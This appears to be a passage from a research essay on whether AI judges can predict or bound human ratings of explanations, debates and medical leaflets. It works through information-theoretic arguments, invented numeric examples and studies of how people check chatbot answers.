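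Whether an AI judge should share people's bias toward long replies depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If a company wants to predict which reply its customers will choose, the judge should share that bias, because it affects their choice. The human raters should still have preferences similar to the customers', since lawyers' preferences, for example, may be a poor guide to what customers prefer.

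If the company wants to know which reply gives correct tax advice, people's votes are another imperfect measure, and a judge that disagrees with them may be right. If the hospital wants leaflets that patients find clear, patients' ratings are the target. If it wants patients to take the right dose, it should test whether they know the dose, because people can find a leaflet clear and still misread it.

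When human ratings are only one measure, they need support from other evidence. Baltes and colleagues recommend comparing several human judges, several AI judges and outside records, such as whether a software change resolved the problem it was meant to fix. They say this raises confidence in a finding but doesn't prove that any one judge is valid. They also note that some researchers reject such comparisons for interpretive work. If two people find different themes in the same interview, one person's reading can't be used to test the other's.

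Some questions have a right answer that people struggle to find. Im's two annotators had the airline's or shop's written policy in front of them when judging whether the agent had followed it. Even after they met to agree on a clearer criterion, their kappa was only 0.31, and they had to settle many labels by discussion. Labeling every conversation compliant matched the final labels 68.8% of the time, more often than the benchmark or the judge did. Im therefore doesn't rank the evaluators on this question, and proposes turning each clause of the policy into a check against the record of what the agent did. People would then need to interpret only the ambiguous clauses.

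## Whether an AI judge's score is an upper bound on what people would score

The upper-bound assumption is that, on a task with a right answer, people would score no higher than an AI judge. If this were true, the judge could be useful even if it often disagreed with people. A team could give a model an explanation, see it fail the task, and cancel the human study. There is a good argument for the assumption, but it doesn't fully justify this use.

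### The argument for a ceiling

Suppose a patient and a second reader read the same leaflet and take the same quiz. The second reader knows everything the patient knows, can reason in every way the patient can, and always picks whichever way works best. On average, the second reader scores at least as well as the patient, because reasoning as the patient does is one of the options.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, prove a version of this. They describe a reader by a set of strategies $V$. Each strategy $f$ turns the available material $X$ into probabilities for the possible answers $Y$, and pays a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the right answer shrinks. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best strategy in the set:

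$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

Giving the right answer a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and giving it 90% costs about 0.15 bits. If a second reader has a set $U$ that contains every strategy in $V$, then

$$H_U(Y \mid X) \le H_V(Y \mid X)$$

because adding options can't make the best option worse. Xu and colleagues also require "optional ignorance", which means that a reader can always ignore the material. Extra material then never hurts on average.

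The framework measures how much information a limited reader can use. In classical information theory, an encrypted message is as informative as the decrypted text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. An ordinary reader can use only the decrypted text. An explanation of an AI model may similarly put information that was already there into a form people can use.

Guo and colleagues use similar reasoning to define a ceiling. Their ideal decision-maker knows how often each piece of information occurs with each state of the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. In their medical example, a physician uses a chest X-ray and a model's risk score to decide whether to order a biopsy. No physician with only that information can do better on average than the ideal decision-maker.

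### What an actual model would have to satisfy

An AI judge is a single program with a single prompt, not an ideal decision-maker. The argument that its score is an upper bound on what people would score applies only under four conditions, any of which can fail: the judge has all the information that people have, can do everything they can do with it, chooses well among its options, and faces the same task under the same scoring.

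People often have information that the model lacks. A physician, for example, can look at the patient as well as the X-ray. Guo and colleagues suggest checking for this by giving the ideal decision-maker people's own decisions as well as the model's data. If its results improve, people knew something that was not in the data.

Such knowledge may explain an encouraging result from 2022, in which people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. The researchers suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. If so, people's knowledge could raise their score above the chatbot's, but this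 advantage will shrink as models learn more.

People may also have strategies that the evaluator doesn't give the model. In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people question a chatbot before answering. They found 72 cases in which a person answered correctly even though the chatbot had been wrong when asked directly. In 40 of these, the person caught the chatbot in a contradiction or worked out the answer from several of its replies. An AI judge that only reads a finished transcript can't question the chatbot in this way.

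A model can also have the right information and use it badly. Guo and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, in place of people, judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, using a list of the features most active inside that model. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised Qwen's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five features raised it by 4. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was well above Qwen's score, so a better judge could have scored higher with the same list.

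Models don't reliably ignore unhelpful material either. Some small models became less accurate after reading debates or explanations, which couldn't happen on average if they ignored whatever didn't help.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the ceiling applies only to averages. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which builds on the same framework, notes that the measure of information for a single item, which it calls pointwise information, can be negative. A model that outscores patients on a quiz may therefore still miss a question that most patients get right.

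Differences in scoring can also make the comparison unreliable. In the study by Hong and Roth, some follow-up questions came with added background facts. Without an explanation, people predicted the answers to these questions correctly 76% of the time, compared with about 63% for GPT-4.1 and about 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because only the models lost points for declining to answer, people's higher score isn't clear evidence against treating the models' scores as an upper bound.

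The debate experiment by Khan and colleagues is a cleaner counterexample, because people judging the debates scored 12 points higher than GPT-4-Turbo did.

Taking the highest score from several models is a useful precaution only if the models use different reading strategies. In the replication of ConSim by Poché and colleagues, the models from Alibaba, Google and Microsoft that stood in for human readers made the same prediction about 85% of the time, so the second and third models added few new strategies.

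### Scores, gains and explanations that don't help

Suppose that a model does satisfy the conditions. It's easy to slide from the claim that the argument supports to two others that it doesn't:

- People's score with the material is no higher than the model's.
- People gain no more from the material than the model does.
- If the material doesn't help the model, it doesn't help people.

Suppose a patient and a model are each asked a yes-or-no question about a medicine. Before reading the leaflet, the patient is guessing and assigns the right answer a probability of 50%. After reading it, the patient assigns 90%. The model already has information about the medicine, so it assigns 95% with or without the leaflet. The table shows how uncertain each is, in bits.

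| | Without leaflet | With leaflet | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Model | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |

The model is less uncertain than the patient in both columns, as the theorem requires. But the theorem doesn't limit the difference between the columns, which is the gain. A hospital that tested the leaflet only on the model would reject a leaflet that works.

Dividing the gain by the room for improvement, as Mayne and colleagues do, doesn't fix the comparison. The model's gain is still zero, and the formula divides by zero for a model that already gets everything right.

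Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output cannot help an ideal decision-maker who already has both. A test that used such a decision-maker as the judge would therefore fail every explanation of this kind. These explanations can help people only because people don't extract everything from the input on their own.

People's gain can even exceed the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from all the available information. Suppose 60% of hotel reviews are genuine, so anyone who always answers "genuine" scores 60%. An ideal decision-maker who reads the reviews scores 75%, a gain of 15 points. People score 50% without help and 70% with an explanation, so they gain 20 points but still score below the ideal. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people that most reviews are genuine would also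 have helped.

In one reanalysed study of fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that mattered most to the model raised people's accuracy by 10 points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. The margins of error overlap, so most of the benefit may have had nothing to do with which words were highlighted. Perhaps people read more carefully. A model that correctly ignored the random highlights would not have improved.

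*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) found what looks like a real case of an explanation that helped people but not GPT-4. The benchmark tests whether explanations help a reader predict how a language model will answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. GPT-4, as the reader, saw ten earlier questions with the other model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicted that model's answer to a new question. Averaged over all twelve topics, none of the four kinds of explanation reliably helped.

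The researchers first checked that GPT-4 could use a good explanation. They built an artificial model that followed a simple formula and wrote explanations they knew were informative. A vague description of the formula cut GPT-4's prediction error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. This is a sensible check for any AI judge, because if a judge can't use good explanations, its poor predictions don't show that an explanation is bad.

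Ten people then did the same task on five of the topics, working 40 hours each. As with GPT-4, no kind of explanation clearly helped them overall. But on hiring decisions, two kinds helped people and not GPT-4, probably because GPT-4 had almost no room to improve. For the model that people were tested on, hiring was the easiest topic to predict, and GPT-4's error there was only 0.02 before it saw any explanation.

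GPT-4 outscored people on almost every comparison in the study, but Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to miss a real effect than to show a false one. I think this is right for any AI judge whose baseline score is far above people's. Someone who treated GPT-4's scores as an upper bound might instead see them as a reason to trust the finding that the explanations don't work.

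As models improve, it becomes more plausible that people can't outscore them. But better models also have more background knowledge before they read an explanation, so if it doesn't help them, that is weaker evidence that it won't help people.

### A correct ceiling and a wrong ranking

Even if an AI judge's score is an upper bound on what people would score, it doesn't establish which method is best for people. In this invented example, a model and a group of people use two methods of explanation.

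| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 90 | 60 |
| Method B | 80 | 75 |

The model scores higher than people with both methods, so its scores are upper bounds on theirs, but they rank the two methods in the wrong order. The bounds show only that people score at most 90 with A and at most 80 with B, so people could still score higher with either method.

An upper bound becomes useful once people have been tested and there is a human score to compare it with. If people score 75 with method B and the model scores 70 with a new method C, then C can't be better for people than B, provided that 70 really is an upper bound. Likewise, if people score 65 with no explanation, C can add at most 5 points.

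Reversals like the one in the table could easily happen when one explanation is long and thorough and the other is short. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether explanations written by language models could teach people a strategy. AI judges rated the explanations highly, but people who read them did no better than people who learned on their own. Short explanations by experts, which focused on the main rule, helped the learners who started out strongest. These results come from exploratory comparisons of subgroups, so they need to be replicated. The paper attributes the gap to the judging criteria, which did not penalize complexity.

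### The seven cases compared

The table summarizes the cases from the earlier sections. "Size of differences" refers to the gain from a debate or an explanation, or to a comparable difference, such as the gap between two groups of texts. The causes listed are the most likely ones, but few of the studies tested them directly.

| Case | Role of the AI | Its level compared with people's | Did the ranking carry over? | Did the size of differences carry over? | Likely cause of divergence |
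|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debates | Stand-in reader | Below, equal or above, depending on the topic | Mostly | Over no help, in one study; over consultancy, no | Prior knowledge, different errors |
| Explanations | Stand-in reader | Mostly above | Generally, but fragile | No | Prior knowledge, ignored material |
| Model reasoning | Rater, small verifier | Rater more favourable, on different questions | No evidence | No evidence for the rater; the verifier's benefit partly carried over | Prior knowledge |
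| Medical chatbots | Simulated person | Above | Weakly for choosing a service; no sign of it for naming conditions | No, the loss was too small | Lost information, too little variety |
| Annotation | Rater | Above crowd workers, often below experts | Real differences seldom reversed but often missed | No | Different errors |
| Grading | Rater | Higher or lower, depending on the writer | Among AI systems, often; with human drafts, no | No, gaps too wide | Different errors |
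| Surveys and experiments | Simulated person | No right answer to score | Often, for survey experiments | No, effects usually too large | Too little variety, prior knowledge |

The assumption that an AI judge's score is an upper bound applies to tasks that people and models can both get right or wrong, which here are mainly the debates, the predictions from explanations and the medical scenarios. For some other rows, it hardly makes sense. A grader who gives an essay 16 isn't doing better than one who gives it 12, and nobody can be more accurate than a retired miner about what that miner thinks of the government.

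An AI judge's score is not always an upper bound on what people would score. In the debates, people scored higher. In the medical trial, people scored below the simulated patients, so the simulation gave a kind of upper bound, but it was a poor guide to how badly people would do.

A single correction, such as subtracting ten points from every AI score, also wouldn't work for every row. Prior knowledge raises a model's score and leaves it less to gain from the material. A model that ignores the material gains nothing from it, but its score may not change much. When users forget to mention a symptom, the human score falls.

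### Mistakes in human oversight

Some errors come from how people handle an AI's answers, and an AI judge may not share them. Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, talked to a version of GPT-3.5, and answered again. They knew the chatbot was right most of the time but not always. When asked the questions directly, it answered three of each person's four correctly.

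People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the chatbot's direct answer. According to the published figures, people answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot's direct answer was wrong. They answered incorrectly in about 103 of the 576 cases where it was right, so overall they got about 31 fewer cases right than if they had always accepted it.

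A judge that always accepts the chatbot's answer scores 75% but never catches a mistake. People who scored lower still correctly answered more than a third of the questions the chatbot got wrong. An upper bound on overall accuracy is therefore not an upper bound on the number of errors caught, which is what an overseer usually cares about.

Half of Recchia and colleagues' participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no clear difference overall but improved their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. The weak model judges that Kenton and colleagues tested showed a similar benefit from hearing both sides, but did worse when the stronger model was right. A team that used only model judges might have rejected the method because of this loss of accuracy, which the human participants didn't show.

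More time and effort didn't solve the problem. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question checking GPT-4's answers online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 74%, or 73% when GPT-4 also suggested what to look up. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

People can also choose a good check and then make a mistake carrying it out. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses how such mistakes affect a review. In its example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks randomly chosen requirements, such as whether a speaker's two sessions overlap. The organiser rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough passes.

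Let $q$ be the largest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and $c$ the smallest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, a botched check always passes a false claim, so the chance of a pass is at most

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

If $q$ is 0.5 and the person slips on one check in twenty, so that $c$ is 0.95, then $\bar{q}$ is 0.525. Requiring five passes in a row brings the risk of accepting a false claim below 5%, since 0.525⁵ is about 0.04. But a true claim then has five chances to fail because of a slip. Even if the model answers every question properly, the person is only guaranteed to accept a true claim with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten checks, the guarantee falls to about 60%.

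An AI judge that made no mistakes would accept every true claim in this example, however many checks it made, so its results would not show that a longer review can be worse for people. It could also favour a kind of review that works less well for people. Zhang and colleagues give a matrix-multiplication example in which they assume how demanding each check is. Five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, but checking the whole result at once with the same total effort does not. They also ran simulations with a language model as the checker, and note that these can't be used to estimate how reliably people would carry out the checks.

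Models share some habits with people. Hong and Roth found that model readers often predicted that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, and human participants described the same shortcut in their comments. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, explanations made the models 20 to 30 percentage points less likely to predict a repeat on follow-up questions written by language models. On those kinds of question, explanations changed people's accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. The measures differ, but models and people can apparently share a habit and still respond differently to explanations.

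### Weaker models, personas and training on human judgements

If a strong model is a poor stand-in for people because it has too much knowledge, a weaker one might do better. An explanation can help it more, and it may need the steps spelled out, as a person does. Using a weaker model worked in OpenAI's experiment with school maths, where solutions written for a small verifier also became easier for people to check.

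In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) rank language models by having them set each other maths problems and attack each other's answers. The person who settles a dispute only has to decide whether one specific objection is correct, such as a counterexample to one step, rather than verify the whole solution. Encouragingly, the ranking of the eight models stayed consistent when weaker models replaced people in this role. But people had a limited role to begin with, because a dispute reached them only when a panel of AI judges failed to agree.

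Both successes involve narrow checks with a definite answer. Elsewhere, weakening the model often makes it less like a person. In Hong and Roth's study, the stronger reader's gain from explanations was closer to people's than the weaker reader's was, though the scoring may explain part of this. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), larger models also tended to match human ratings better. The small models that judged debates were swayed by which side spoke first, a weakness that wouldn't reveal much about people.

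A person who knows nothing about a medicine can still follow a clear paragraph about it, but a small model may lack both the facts and the ability to follow. It's probably better to withhold only the facts, as Khan and colleagues did by hiding the story from both human and AI judges. Their two groups of judges agreed more closely on a gain than those in any of the other six cases. Evaluators could do something similar with invented medicines or unpublished documents.

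Telling a model to play someone who knows less doesn't remove the model's own knowledge. The simulated patients in the medical trial and the personas in the COVID-19 debates both outscored the people they were meant to imitate. A persona can change the opinions and tone of a model's answers, but there is little evidence that it reproduces a particular person's gaps in understanding.

Training on human judgements has worked best so far. It made the simulated chatbot users in Chang and colleagues' study better predictors of real ones, and showing a judge some expert verdicts corrected much of its bias against human literature reviews. But the improvement may not transfer. A model trained on real users' messages, for example, did poorly at playing customers. A fair test therefore uses both new people and methods that were absent from the training data, because the judge may otherwise have learned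 only which method people preferred in that data.

The training data should also keep individual judgements separate. In the study of recommender systems, people disagreed with one another much more than the models did. A judge trained on average ratings couldn't learn how much people disagree, so a company couldn't use it to predict that an explanation most customers like would confuse a fifth of them.

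A judge that has learned to predict people's scores well can't also give an upper bound on them, because it has learned to make people's mistakes. If patients usually overlook a warning at the bottom of a leaflet, a good judge of this kind overlooks it too. A hospital that also wants to know the most that anyone could get from the leaflet needs a second, different judge that finds the warning.
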